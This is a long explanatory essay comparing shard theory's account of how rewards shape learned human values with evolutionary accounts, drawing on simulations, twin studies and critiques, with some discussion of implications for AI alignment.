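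But a baby doesn't need to know about reward circuits to look forward to something sweet. Pope and Turner assume that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations, which would include sweetness. If a baby's brain predicts a sweet taste just before she sips, credit assignment could strengthen that prediction's influence too, and she would end up with a sweetness shard alongside the juice shard. They accept that "hedonic" shards like this can form. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. People can still care about many things besides pleasure, but the juice story gives no way to work out how much they care about each.

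A learner can also come across reward by accident. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (June 2024) describes rats that could press a lever to switch on an electrode in a part of the brain called the septum. They pressed it until they were exhausted and ignored food and water even when close to death. They needed no concept of reward for this, because one press was enough to start strengthening the habit.

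*Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* claims that, in general, sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning algorithms will tend to choose behaviour that wireheads. A commenter agreed that reward would strengthen such behaviour, but only if the learner tried it. Consistent with this, Turner advises parents to keep cocaine out of the crib until the child can understand addiction. Shards can protect people from wireheading only if those people can foresee it, which a rat with a lever can't do.

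A more basic difficulty is that Turner developed his argument for methods like REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly. A learner that instead predicted how much reward each action would bring and picked the highest would have reward as its target by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question.

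Brains may work partly in this second way. Dopamine neurons appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, so something in the brain must be predicting reward. Whether people also choose their actions by those predictions is a question for neuroscience. Pope and Turner's conclusion about juice depends on which learning rule the brain uses, and they leave that open.

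de Font Reaulx explains the refusal to wirehead differently, by comparing reward to perception. Light on the retina gives the brain evidence about how far away an object is, but what the brain is trying to estimate is the distance and not the light. On this account reward signals are evidence about how valuable something is, and artificial reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. People would then have a reason to distrust the wire even if no existing shard opposed it. On Pope and Turner's account, what matters is only what the person already wants and expects to lose.

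### What the theory rejects and what it still needs

Pope and Turner think human values are complex but the process that forms them is mostly simple. They reject the view that these values are "hack after evolutionary hack", a pile of separate drives that evolution added one at a time, though they write that the strangeness of human values makes this view tempting.

A reader asked whether the claim was really that evolution had done almost nothing to shape human values. He suggested a milder interpretation, in which people have a general learning algorithm and evolution added some nudges that steer it towards things like friendship and eating when hungry. Humans would then differ from chimpanzees mostly because they have a scaled-up version of the algorithm and live in a different environment, and the nudges would hardly have needed to change.

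Turner replied that this was correct. He rejected the view that genes determine much of value formation in a complicated way, so that values are "more like adaptations and less like exaptations". An exaptation is a feature that now has a different function from the one selection shaped it for. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they were used for flight. Turner thinks of values as learned artifacts of simple training signals. He added that he had not yet read much evolutionary psychology but expected to find most of it implausible.

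This is a weaker denial than the phrase about hacks suggests. Selection produced the sugar circuit in the juice story, which distinguishes sugar from other tastes and takes account of hunger. Without it, the baby would have no more reason to learn to reach for juice than for a spoon. To explain why people care about children, Pope and Turner propose further innate mechanisms, perhaps a crude smile detector connected to reward and a tendency to look at things with large eyes.

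For many values, nobody knows what the evolved rewards are. Someone who sends a drunken text may be embarrassed the next day, and the embarrassment seems to act as a penalty. Genes can't contain a detector for embarrassing texts, and Pope and Turner say they don't really understand how the brain produces the penalty. When a reader asked how simple rewards could lead to romantic jealousy, Turner answered "I don't know", then offered guesses about imitation and the experience of ending up alone.

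Another commenter said he would withhold judgment until somebody specified the rewards. He pointed out that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else but don't learn to care about other people, so he suspected innate rewards play a big role. His example is consistent with the theory, because a brain with different rewards should learn different values, but it suggests that much of the explanation lies in a part of the brain the theory hardly describes.

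Some behaviour also seems to appear without the right history of reward. Rats starved of salt, for example, are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. When a reader raised this case, the reply conceded that it counts against an account based only on learning, and that explanations in which genes hard-code more predict it better.

### How well it explains people

The theory works best for behaviour that changes with context. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. Pope and Turner explain that people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, so seeing a child activates the relevant shard much more strongly than knowing about one. Turner notices something similar in his own friendships. He has often found time with friends rewarding, like the person in CHAI's example whose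 friend smiles, and he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them.

People avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket so that they won't be tempted. This makes sense if seeing sweets activates a shard that was inactive before, and if other shards influence the choice of route. Someone who had simply weighed sweets against health would have no reason to avoid the aisle, since they could walk down it and buy nothing.

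These explanations cover facts that everyone already knew. To show that the theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner made up a false claim, that people become timid among tall sunflowers. They found no history of reward that would produce such a shard. A reader replied that he could invent one by treating sunflowers as a symbol of nature, and his version doesn't clearly break any rule of the theory. Pope and Turner also reported a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it.

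Another reader asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong. The reply was that the theory is best tested through its assumptions, because people's shards depend on their histories and almost any arrangement of values could arise from some history. That describes the problem fairly, but it means the theory predicts little about a particular person unless someone has recorded what rewarded them.

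One reviewer on LessWrong thought most of the theory's claims were at least roughly true but almost none of the true ones were original. Researchers on predictive processing, and others who model the mind as many agents, had already described most of it. He thought the new claims were confused, especially the one about what the genome can't access, and he complained that the new vocabulary made the existing research harder to find. The resemblance to older work isn't evidence that the theory is false, and the reader who brought up the lamprey took it as independent support. When someone else compared shards to behavioural economists' idea that people construct their preferences at the moment of choice, the reply was that shard theory is meant to explain where those preferences come from.

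One critic made a related complaint, that shard theory was mostly "a sexy name" for Steven Byrnes's picture of drives in the brain, with some suggestive talk of shards as agents and some claims about AI. Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, had already argued that most of the cortex learns from scratch. Shard theory's proponents replied that they owed him an enormous debt, including for many private conversations. They denied that shards are agents and said their own interest was in how shards interact, bargain and give rise to biases and moral reflection. Much of that research was still only planned.

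*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* examines the psychology in more detail and finds good support for the emphasis on context. In a 2016 experiment, for example, people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. Colours that had earned money before kept catching their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But conditioning is only one of many kinds of learning. People can learn to want something without forming a concept of it, whereas in the juice story the shard comes to depend on a concept of juice.

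The article's main criticism is that shard theory leaves out top-down influences. Neuroscientists distinguish attention that a stimulus captures from attention that a person directs towards a goal, such as listening to a dull lecture. Someone might want a carton of juice in the office fridge but leave it there after remembering that it belongs to a colleague. Pope and Turner can describe this as one shard outbidding another, as they do with the sweets aisle, but they don't explain how people arrive at a new goal by thinking. A commenter on *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* argued that people choose explicit goals through a different process from the one that builds habits. He also thought that shards can't hide their predictions from one another, because complex predictions pass through consciousness.

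Pope and Turner said in their original post that they were leaving out moral reasoning, imitation and the values people absorb from their culture. This is a large omission if, as the 2024 article suggests, most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them.

The article also objects that a dog with the same experiences as a person would end up with quite different values, even though the two brains have most of the same parts. That is probably true, but it is a problem only for the view that experience alone determines values. Dogs have evolved different rewards, so shard theory also predicts that they will learn to want different things.

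## How fitness, reward and learned values are connected

In Yudkowsky's account, dogs and people have different rewards because their ancestors faced different problems. Shard theory doesn't explain that difference, but it does explain how rewards shape learned values. The two accounts therefore cover different parts of one causal chain.

### From selection to values

The genes that selection has made common build brains in which reward circuitry determines which events count as rewarding and a learning process determines what a reward changes. An animal with such a brain develops its values through its experiences in the place where it grows up. Those values affect how many young it raises, and so which gene variants are common in the next generation.

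Yudkowsky's essay mostly covers the steps from selection to reward. Shard theory takes the reward circuitry as given and covers the steps from reward to values.

This is two-level optimization, in which an outer process selects the settings of an inner learning process, which shapes behaviour. Selection doesn't adjust anyone's values directly. A variant that made people fond of one berry bush would be useless once the bush died, but a variant that makes sweetness rewarding can help wherever there is fruit.

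Two gaps can separate what a learner values from what increases its fitness. The fitness-reward gap is the difference between what selection favoured and what the evolved reward circuitry rewards. Contraception shows this gap, because the brain still rewards sex that can't lead to a child. The reward-value gap is the difference between what the reward signal rewards and what the learner comes to pursue. People show this gap when they refuse to wirehead, passing up an enormous reward because they care about other things.

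The gap between learned values and reward can partly offset the gap between reward and fitness. A woman with diabetes who has come to care about staying healthy may turn down a cake even though her brain would reward her for eating it. Her values have moved away from reward, and this brings her behaviour closer to what would have helped an ancestor survive.

Pope thinks people in new surroundings are better at getting reward than at leaving descendants. This seems right for someone who moves from a farming village to a city, finds plenty of food and company, and has one child or none. But reward and descendants have no common unit, so it is hard to say how much better people are at getting one than the other.

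### Which rewards serve fitness best

Yudkowsky explains the fitness-reward gap by what selection was unable to build. One might therefore expect a designer with a free hand to reward fitness and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made it possible to test this. They judge a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state an animal can be in, by how fit it makes an animal that learns from it. In a longer paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition as an equation. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

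r* = arg max over r in 𝓡 of 𝔼[F(h)], where w ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), w⟩.

Here A is the learner, including its learning algorithm and its limitations. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions it could have, and r is one of them. The environment w is drawn at random from the ones the learner might be born into, and P gives the probability of each. ⟨A(r), w⟩ stands for A living in w and learning from r, and h is the history of everything it observes and does in that life. F(h) is the fitness of that history, such as the number of offspring. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" picks out the r with the highest average fitness, which is r*, the optimal reward function.

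One gives the same reward function to many learners, puts each in a different environment, and averages their fitness. They learn only from r, and F is used only to choose between reward functions.

The set 𝓡 also includes a fitness-based reward function, which might give 1 for the birth of a child and 0 for everything else. The optimal function is the best in the set, so on average it does at least as well as the fitness-based one. Whether it does better depends on the learner and its environments.

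Singh and colleagues put a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal relieved the animal's hunger for one time step and added one to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The locations of food and water varied between environments but stayed the same throughout the animal's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed in the rewards they assigned to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

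The best reward function penalized thirst. A hungry animal got −0.01 at each step if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was, while a meal brought a reward of 0.5 or 1. Every function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the animals spent too little time eating.

Each animal learned its own route between food and water. No reward function could have supplied the route, because the corners holding food and water changed from one environment to the next. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards capture what stays the same across environments, while learning captures what is particular to one of them. Likewise, evolution could build in a reward for sugar, but a desire for juice pouches has to be learned.

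In another of their experiments, the food was in boxes that the animal had to open, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open. Animals with this function learned to open the empty boxes, which would have looked like play, so they were ready when food appeared.

Rewarding only fitness can also fail badly. Singh and colleagues simulated a bird looking for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until they were in the same square, and whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared in a different corridor. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps, because they planned as if food would be where they had found it before, and got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate about 61. Birds with the best reward function, which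 gave a little weight to eating and much more to actions they hadn't taken recently in the same state, ate about 409.

These results suggest that much of the gap between fitness and reward isn't a failure of selection. Rewarding only fitness would have been a mistake even for an engineer who wanted these animals to be fit, because the animals had short lives and limited knowledge of their surroundings. Rewards for drinking and exploring made up for those limits. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple reward for fitness would be enough for a learner with plenty of time and a good enough algorithm. They also quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood the world would do best by trying to have as many descendants as possible. Without that understanding, it helps to value things like eating and sex for their own sake. Yudkowsky's imaginary fitness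 maximizer fits this argument well, because he gave it the knowledge that real animals lack.

The equation also precisely describes evolutionary mismatch. The optimal reward function depends on P, the range of environments. If the environments change, the reward function that was best may become a poor one, as may have happened with the reward for sweetness. The fitness-reward gap therefore includes rewards that usefully differed from fitness from the start, and others that became unhelpful after the environments changed.

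The equation is much less informative about the gap between reward and learned values, because it has no separate term for what the learner comes to value. In the experiment with food and water, the animals learned to predict reward and, apart from occasional random moves, chose whatever they predicted would bring the most. They had no reason to turn reward down, though they could be wrong about where it was.

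### Inheriting a way to evaluate

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards by trying thousands of functions on small grids, whereas natural selection can work only with the animals alive at the time. *Learning and evolution* compares the information available to evolution with the information available to an individual as it learns. Evolution gets one number per lifetime, the number of offspring, while an individual gets a continuous stream of information through its senses that tells it only very indirectly how well it is doing. Evolution may solve this problem by producing brains that turn what they sense into their own reward signals.

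In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) used a simulation to find out whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. The simulated world was a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each agent had two small neural networks, which are sets of adjustable connections that turn inputs into outputs. An evaluation network rated how good the agent's situation was, and an action network determined its movements.

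Agents inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during life. If the evaluation network's rating rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat it in similar situations, and if the rating fell, the agent became less likely to repeat it. The programmers didn't specify which situations were good. An agent whose evaluation network gave a high rating to being near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably leave few offspring.

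*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) explains why some of an animal's evaluation must be innate. An animal can learn to evaluate its actions, but it needs another evaluation to guide that learning. If that second evaluation were also learned, it would need a third to guide it, and so on without end. At least one evaluation must therefore be innate, so shard theory needs evolved rewards however much it attributes to experience.

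Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. But they reported no statistical tests and left out many details needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 4,000 times for each kind of agent, for up to 2,000 steps per run. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average. Those with learning alone lasted 1,015, and those with evolution alone lasted 837, which was worse than the 864 steps for agents that moved at random.

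This supports the original ranking but suggests that evolution added only a little in runs this short. The agents' design mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, learning alone kept populations going for 1,149 steps, longer than learning and evolution together had with neural networks. The simulation is good evidence that inherited evaluations can guide learning, but it can't be used to measure how much evolution and learning each contribute in real animals.

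Ackley and Littman reported two further effects in much longer runs, of more than three million steps. One was the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. Early agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but later generations were increasingly born with a tendency to approach them. This happened because agents that started out closer to the useful behaviour did better and their genes spread, not because agents inherited what their parents had learned. An evolved drive can therefore begin as something that each ancestor had to learn.

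The other effect was shielding. Once agents are born acting well, a bad evaluation network does them little harm, so selection no longer removes it. If this happens in nature, some of an animal's rewards may be poor guides to fitness even in the environment where it evolved.

Learning can also change how fast evolution goes. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed that when an advantage depends on many genes at once, a learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing a new organism, while being much faster and taking less energy. Batali and Grundy point out that in that model the experimenters decided when a learner had found the answer, so the learners didn't need an evolved reward system.

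In other cases learning slows evolution down. Suppose one animal is born able to find two meals a day and another only one. If both learn to find four, selection can no longer favour the first for its foraging. But if the first learns to find four and the second only one and a half, the difference between them has grown, and selection should act faster.

Batali and Grundy ran their own simulations because they thought Ackley and Littman had made evaluation too easy. Ackley and Littman's agents could sense their own health and energy, which determined whether they survived and reproduced. Batali and Grundy's agents had no such information about which features of their world affected fitness. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, but others did not. The evaluations also tended to depart from fitness in consistent ways, and these distortions, like the thirst penalty, often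 served fitness by helping the agents behave well.

### Berries, sweetener and time

A toy example with one number shows both gaps. An animal has a learned value V for the sight of a red berry, which is its prediction of the reward from eating one. V starts at 0, and after each berry the animal updates it:

new V = V + 0.2 × (reward − V).

The 0.2 is the learning rate. The animals in the food and water experiment used the same rule, with an added term for later rewards. If every berry is sweet and sweetness brings a reward of 1, V is 0.2 after one berry, 0.36 after two, and 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, after ten.

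Now suppose the berries contain no calories and someone has coated them with artificial sweetener. The reward is still 1, so V still rises to 0.89, and the animal learns to seek out food that does nothing for it. Its learning has worked exactly as before. The trouble lies in the fitness-reward gap, because the circuit responds to sweetness and not to whether the food helps the animal reproduce. (Real brains are harder to fool. Mice, at least, also have sensors in the gut that respond to sugar and not to artificial sweetener, and they learn from those signals too.)

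A gap between reward and learned value appears when an animal has learned from ten sweet berries and the next crop looks the same but tastes of nothing. The reward is now 0, but after three of these bland berries V is still 0.89 × 0.8^3, or about 0.46, so the animal still seeks red berries about half as strongly as before. After ten bland berries, V is below 0.1.

Selection would take far longer to change the reward for sweetness itself. Suppose 1% of a population carries a variant that makes artificial sweetener unrewarding, and carriers leave 1% more offspring than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

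ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 920.

At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years. Saccharin, the first artificial sweetener, dates from 1879, about six generations ago. In that time the variant would have risen from 1% to about 1.06%. Even this calculation favors selection, because it assumes that the advantage never changes and that the variant is already common enough not to disappear by chance.

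V is much simpler than a real shard, because it is a single number attached to a single sight and doesn't depend on context. A person with a berry shard can plan a trip to a hillside they have never visited, or weigh the trip against seeing a friend. V also falls smoothly towards zero, and one number can't represent old learning that survives after the response stops. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at a signal that no longer brought food, but after a rest they salivated at it again.

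The toy animal also does nothing to protect its values. It keeps eating bland berries until it hardly cares about them, which closes the gap between reward and value. People who refuse to wirehead never have the experience that might change what they want, so their gap can last a lifetime. Such a lasting gap also requires values that, unlike V, aren't just predictions of reward. An animal guided by V would wirehead as soon as it predicted the reward.

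### Does learning screen off evolution?

Pope claims that once we take into account a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, these screen off the influence of evolution on that person's values. The term comes from the study of probability and causation. If you know how much fuel is in a car's tank, finding out whether the driver filled it on Monday or Tuesday won't change your estimate of how far the car can go. In Pope's case, the claim is that

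P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment, evolutionary history) = P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment).

Suppose a freak accident assembled a baby, atom by atom, that was identical to an ordinary newborn. If it grew up in the same home with the same experiences, it should come to have the same values, apart from differences due to chance. Its lack of an evolutionary history would make no difference, because evolution affects an ordinary baby only through the baby's body and surroundings, and those would be the same.

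This is another reason to reject the idea that everyone secretly wants descendants. If that desire isn't in a person's brain, their ancestry can't add it. It also explains why evolution alone accounts for little of the difference between people. Two sisters share the same evolutionary history, so if one loves horses and the other the cello, the explanation has to involve their particular genes and experiences.

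But the claim is true only if Pope's list includes everything that genes contribute. Genes also build reflexes, initial wiring, and hormones that change a person's interests at puberty. If "learning process" covers all of this, the claim is true but nearly trivial, since even someone who believes that genes install hundreds of detailed desires can accept it. If it means a simple, general way of learning, the claim is much stronger, and screening off doesn't support it. Whether the stronger claim is true depends on how much of a desire genes can specify.

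Evolution also shapes a baby's values through the environment. A baby grows up among people whose brains reward them for smiling at babies, feeding them and keeping them close. If selection had produced different parents, the baby would have had different experiences. Holding the environment fixed leaves out this influence, even though it helped cause the baby's values.

Nobody can write down a person's reward circuitry in full, so evolutionary history remains useful evidence about it. Cats descend from meat-eaters and have lost a working receptor for sweetness. Someone who knew only what the ancestors of cats and humans ate could guess which of the two would learn to like cake. They wouldn't need to know about the ancestors if they had a full description of both brains.

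Pope says that evolution shaped human values through the learning process and reward circuitry. He uses this claim to argue that human learning is a better guide than human evolution to what AI systems will come to value.

### What culture adds

Much of what a person learns comes from what other people have already learned. In *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, the computer scientist Richard Belew treats culture alongside evolution and individual learning. Like genes, culture passes between generations, but people can also pick it up from friends, teachers and strangers at any age.

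Chilli peppers show how fast learned tastes can spread. They contain a chemical that activates pain receptors in the mouth, and young children usually dislike it. Traders brought the plants from the Americas to Asia about 500 years ago, or roughly 20 generations, and people across India, Thailand and Sichuan now eat them every day. In that time, a gene variant with a 1% advantage would go from 1% of a population to about 1.2%, and even one with a 10% advantage would reach only about 6%. The taste for chilli must have spread mainly because people cooked with it and their children learned to like it.

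Copying can be faster still. If the ratio of people who have a habit to people who don't doubles every year, the habit goes from 1% of a population to 99% in a little over 13 years. (The doubling is invented, but songs and slang often spread much faster.)

Under Pope's claim, culture is part of the environment, so it doesn't break the chain from reward to values. A child in Sichuan still has to acquire the taste over many meals, and rewards such as the pleasure of eating with the family may help. But shard theory describes what happens in that one child, not why the child was served that food.

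A commenter who agreed with much of shard theory thought it gave culture far too small a role. In the commenter's view, human values result mostly from a long social process in which groups worked out how to live together. Individuals absorb those values mainly through language, by learning which ideas go together, and innate drives then connect these abstract ideas to things people care about. If this is right, people first learn many values through prediction, and reinforcement strengthens them only later. Someone can learn that honour is important from hundreds of conversations and stories before ever being rewarded for acting honourably.

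Culture also affects selection. In several populations that kept dairy animals, gene variants that let adults digest milk became common within roughly the past ten thousand years. People taught their children to keep herds, which made these variants more useful. Culture therefore affects both what children learn within a few years and, over thousands of years, which genes they inherit, so it isn't simply a link between genes and learning.

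The table compares evolved drives with learned shards and leaves out culture. The Baldwin effect blurs the distinction over many generations, and many adult desires are partly evolved and partly learned.

| | Evolved drive | Learned shard |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common different gene variants are in a population | Connections in one individual's brain |
| By what signal | Reproductive success, including effects on relatives, which amounts to one result per lifetime | Rewards, which can come many times a day |
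| How fast | About 920 generations for a variant with a 1% advantage to go from 1% to 99% | About ten rewarded trials in the berry example, and probably years for a complex value |
| Where it is stored | In the genome, from which each new brain develops | In the individual's brain, until death |
| How far individuals share it | Across most of the species, with some genetic variation | As far as their rewards, experiences and culture are alike |
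| What would alter it | Selection over many generations (a drug or an injury can change how it works in one person) | New experiences or different rewards, unless the person avoids them |

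## How much of a desire the genome can specify

Yudkowsky, Pope and Turner all accept that genes build a reward for sugar. It is less clear whether genes can also attach a feeling to an idea such as family or death. If they can, many adult desires could be evolved drives; otherwise, people must mostly learn those desires, even the ones that nearly everyone has.

### Turner's argument

In July 2022, in an essay on his website turntrout, Turner argued that genes mostly can't do this. His main example is the fear of death:

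1. To fear death itself, and not just pain or heights, a person needs a concept of death, and people learn that concept after birth.
2. Nobody could predict from the genome which neurons will come to encode it.
3. Genes can connect a circuit only to places that are predictable before learning starts, such as the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye.
4. So genes can't build a circuit that responds with fear when a person is thinking about death, and only then.

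He compares this with a problem in AI. Suppose programmers want to build an AI that values trees. It will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but the programmers don't know beforehand which parts of the network will encode it, so they can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Genes are likewise fixed before the brain has learned anything.

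If Turner is right, there is also no innate circuit that detects thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or someone's higher status. He had assumed that such circuits existed, and that one of them might reward him when he thought about helping his friends.

He doesn't deny that genes influence every concept a person has, much as programmers influence everything in a network they train. He also has no objection to innate circuits that respond to the senses, such as one that detects cute faces from the eye's signals and releases reward. If the cortex starts out largely random, the second step is very likely, but he notes that the argument could hold without that assumption.

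People sometimes make a cruder argument from storage space. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so genes can't list the connections one by one. But a short program can generate a very large structure, and a circuit for one important fear might take up little of the genome. Turner's argument is about where such a circuit would attach, so it would apply even if the genome were a thousand times as long.

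The essay claims that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Information inaccessibility is a problem that AI alignment can somehow surmount, and the genome surmounted it.
2. The genome solves the problem in a way that people can't replicate for AI alignment.
3. The genome can't directly address "the vast majority of interesting human cognitive events, concepts, and properties".

AI alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Turner believes genes can't locate most concepts in the brain, and he thinks this would matter enormously for alignment if true. Most people care about others, so there would have to be some way to produce that concern without first locating the concept of "other people" in the brain. It would matter equally if genes could locate concepts by a method that programmers could copy.

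The words "vast majority" allow for exceptions. If genes could reach only five concepts, such as death, mother, child, mate and rival, Turner's conclusion would still be true, but those five might account for much of what people care about.

### Ways to reach a learned concept

Concepts may form in more predictable places than Turner thinks, a possibility he considers himself. Children might learn to see edges, then shapes, then people, with each step forming in a reliable position relative to the one before. A circuit could then access the concept of a person at its usual location.

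He replies that people blind from birth have brains with a very different layout, so their concept of a person should form somewhere else. The circuit would then miss it, and blind people would care less about others, but they don't.

This reply depends on how much a concept's location in the brain varies with experience. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned the brains of people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of the fusiform gyrus, which responds to the sight of faces in sighted people, responded selectively to faces in the blind participants too. Recognising a face by touch is much simpler than having a concept of a person, and a scanner can't pick out individual neurons. But the result suggests that at least some learned categories end up in the same region despite very different experience.

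The genome might also be able to specify a concept that has no fixed location in the brain. A commenter on Turner's essay imagined a genome that encoded a few pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a circuit could run through the pictures, check which neurons responded most strongly, and connect to those. The commenter didn't think this actually happens, but suggested that genes could pick out death in a similar way, as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures powerless. The description wouldn't have to be exact, as long as no other concept fitted it better.

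Turner accepted that such a genome was possible in theory, but he compared the idea to many AI alignment proposals that sound plausible but probably wouldn't work in practice. He also pointed out that people have to learn many of the concepts in the description, so genes would have trouble finding those as well.

Another defender of his argument pointed out that adults often have to tell children that a dead person hasn't just gone away or fallen into a long sleep. If genes attached fear to the concept of death, children should become afraid of death as soon as they understand it. The defender thought that people avoid death because it would stop them from getting the other things they want. This explains the avoidance of death well, since death interferes with almost every other goal. It works less well for jealousy or the love of one's children, which often interfere with other goals.

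Imprinting in young birds is a real example of a simple detector attaching a drive to something the animal has yet to learn about. Soon after hatching, a chick will follow a large moving object nearby and learn to recognise it. The object is normally the mother, but it can be a person or even a glider. Turner replied that imprinting relies on what the chick can sense, so nothing about it was ever inaccessible. This is true of the cue, but the chick ends up following one particular hen, whose appearance no gene could have specified.

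One reader doubted that the two sides disagreed, because people might describe the same process as either a roundabout method or specifying a desire directly. Turner pointed to his definition, a hardcoded circuit that fires when someone is thinking about death and not otherwise. Pope added that the essay didn't deny that genes influence preferences, which they could do, for example, by building rewards for sensations that usually accompany sex.

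Another reader suggested testing instead whether a change in someone's genes could alter only their attitude to seeking power. If it could, genes would have fine control over that concept, however indirect. Pope replied that he and Turner cared about how genes exerted that control, because they hoped to use a similar mechanism for AI.

Turner has repeatedly changed his estimate of how likely it is that genes reach several interesting concepts of this kind. According to notes he added to the essay on turntrout, he started below 4%, rose to about 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and dropped to 3% in August 2022, partly because of arguments the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking in chicks innate, and Lehrman objected that research by Kuo traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This objection is a good reason to look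 for the mechanism behind behavior called "innate", but it gives shard theory little support, because the chick's head movements in the egg aren't reinforced with food.

In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%. He had helped develop gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen examples to a chosen part of the network. He thought that genes might do something similar in the cortex, so that some concepts end up in roughly predictable places. Nobody has shown that they do, but he is now far less confident in his conclusion than he was when shard theory began.

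### Miller's objection from heritability

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a long critique of shard theory. He called the theory a "Blank Slate" theory, meaning one that accepts a few innate rewards and attributes almost everything else to experience.

Miller thought Turner had misunderstood evolution. He wrote that gene variants that happen to build slightly better brains become more common, and that genes never have to scan an adult brain to find the neurons that represent death. He argued that, by Turner's reasoning, genes couldn't specify a spine or a retina either.

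A commenter replied that Miller had confused evolution with development. Selection can favour people who avoid death, but Turner was asking how that avoidance develops in each brain. Genes can build a blink reflex before birth, but babies aren't born afraid of death or wanting dollar bills. The comparison with a spine fails because a spine, unlike a fear of death, doesn't have to connect to anything its owner learns later.

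Miller also argued that animals reliably respond to predators, mates and kin, so development can't limit selection very much. Turner replied that people would see the successes and miss the failures. He imagined frogs that learn to predict a dangerous undercurrent that has no visible sign. Selection might be unable to make them avoid it, and a biologist impressed by what else frogs do well might never notice the failure.

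Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable. He cited studies of moral, religious and political attitudes, food preferences and much else, and gave a figure of about 40% for political values. Heritability is a ratio:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences / total variation.

Researchers usually estimate it from twins who grew up together. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

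heritability = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)
shared environment = 2r_DZ − r_MZ.

Shared environment means everything other than genes that makes children in the same family more alike. Sources of the remaining variation include accidents, friends that only one twin has, and measurement error.

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, many of them counted more than once. Across all traits, the correlations were 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.60. The estimates in the original studies averaged 0.49. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers chose a statistical model for each study.

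No trait had an average heritability of zero. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* calls this pattern the first law of behavioural genetics. It is good evidence that genes have some influence on what people value.

The figures for values support Miller less than the overall average does. The table shows the results of applying the two formulas to correlations from Polderman and colleagues. They are rough because the correlations for identical and fraternal twins come from partly different sets of studies.

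| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Social values were among the least heritable groups of traits. Families seem to matter for them, although Miller had written that shared family environment explains much less about people's values than one might expect. The true heritability is probably higher than the 0.16 estimate, because couples often have similar politics and religion. Byrnes's essay *Heritability* explains that when similar people have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas then count some genetic influence as family environment.

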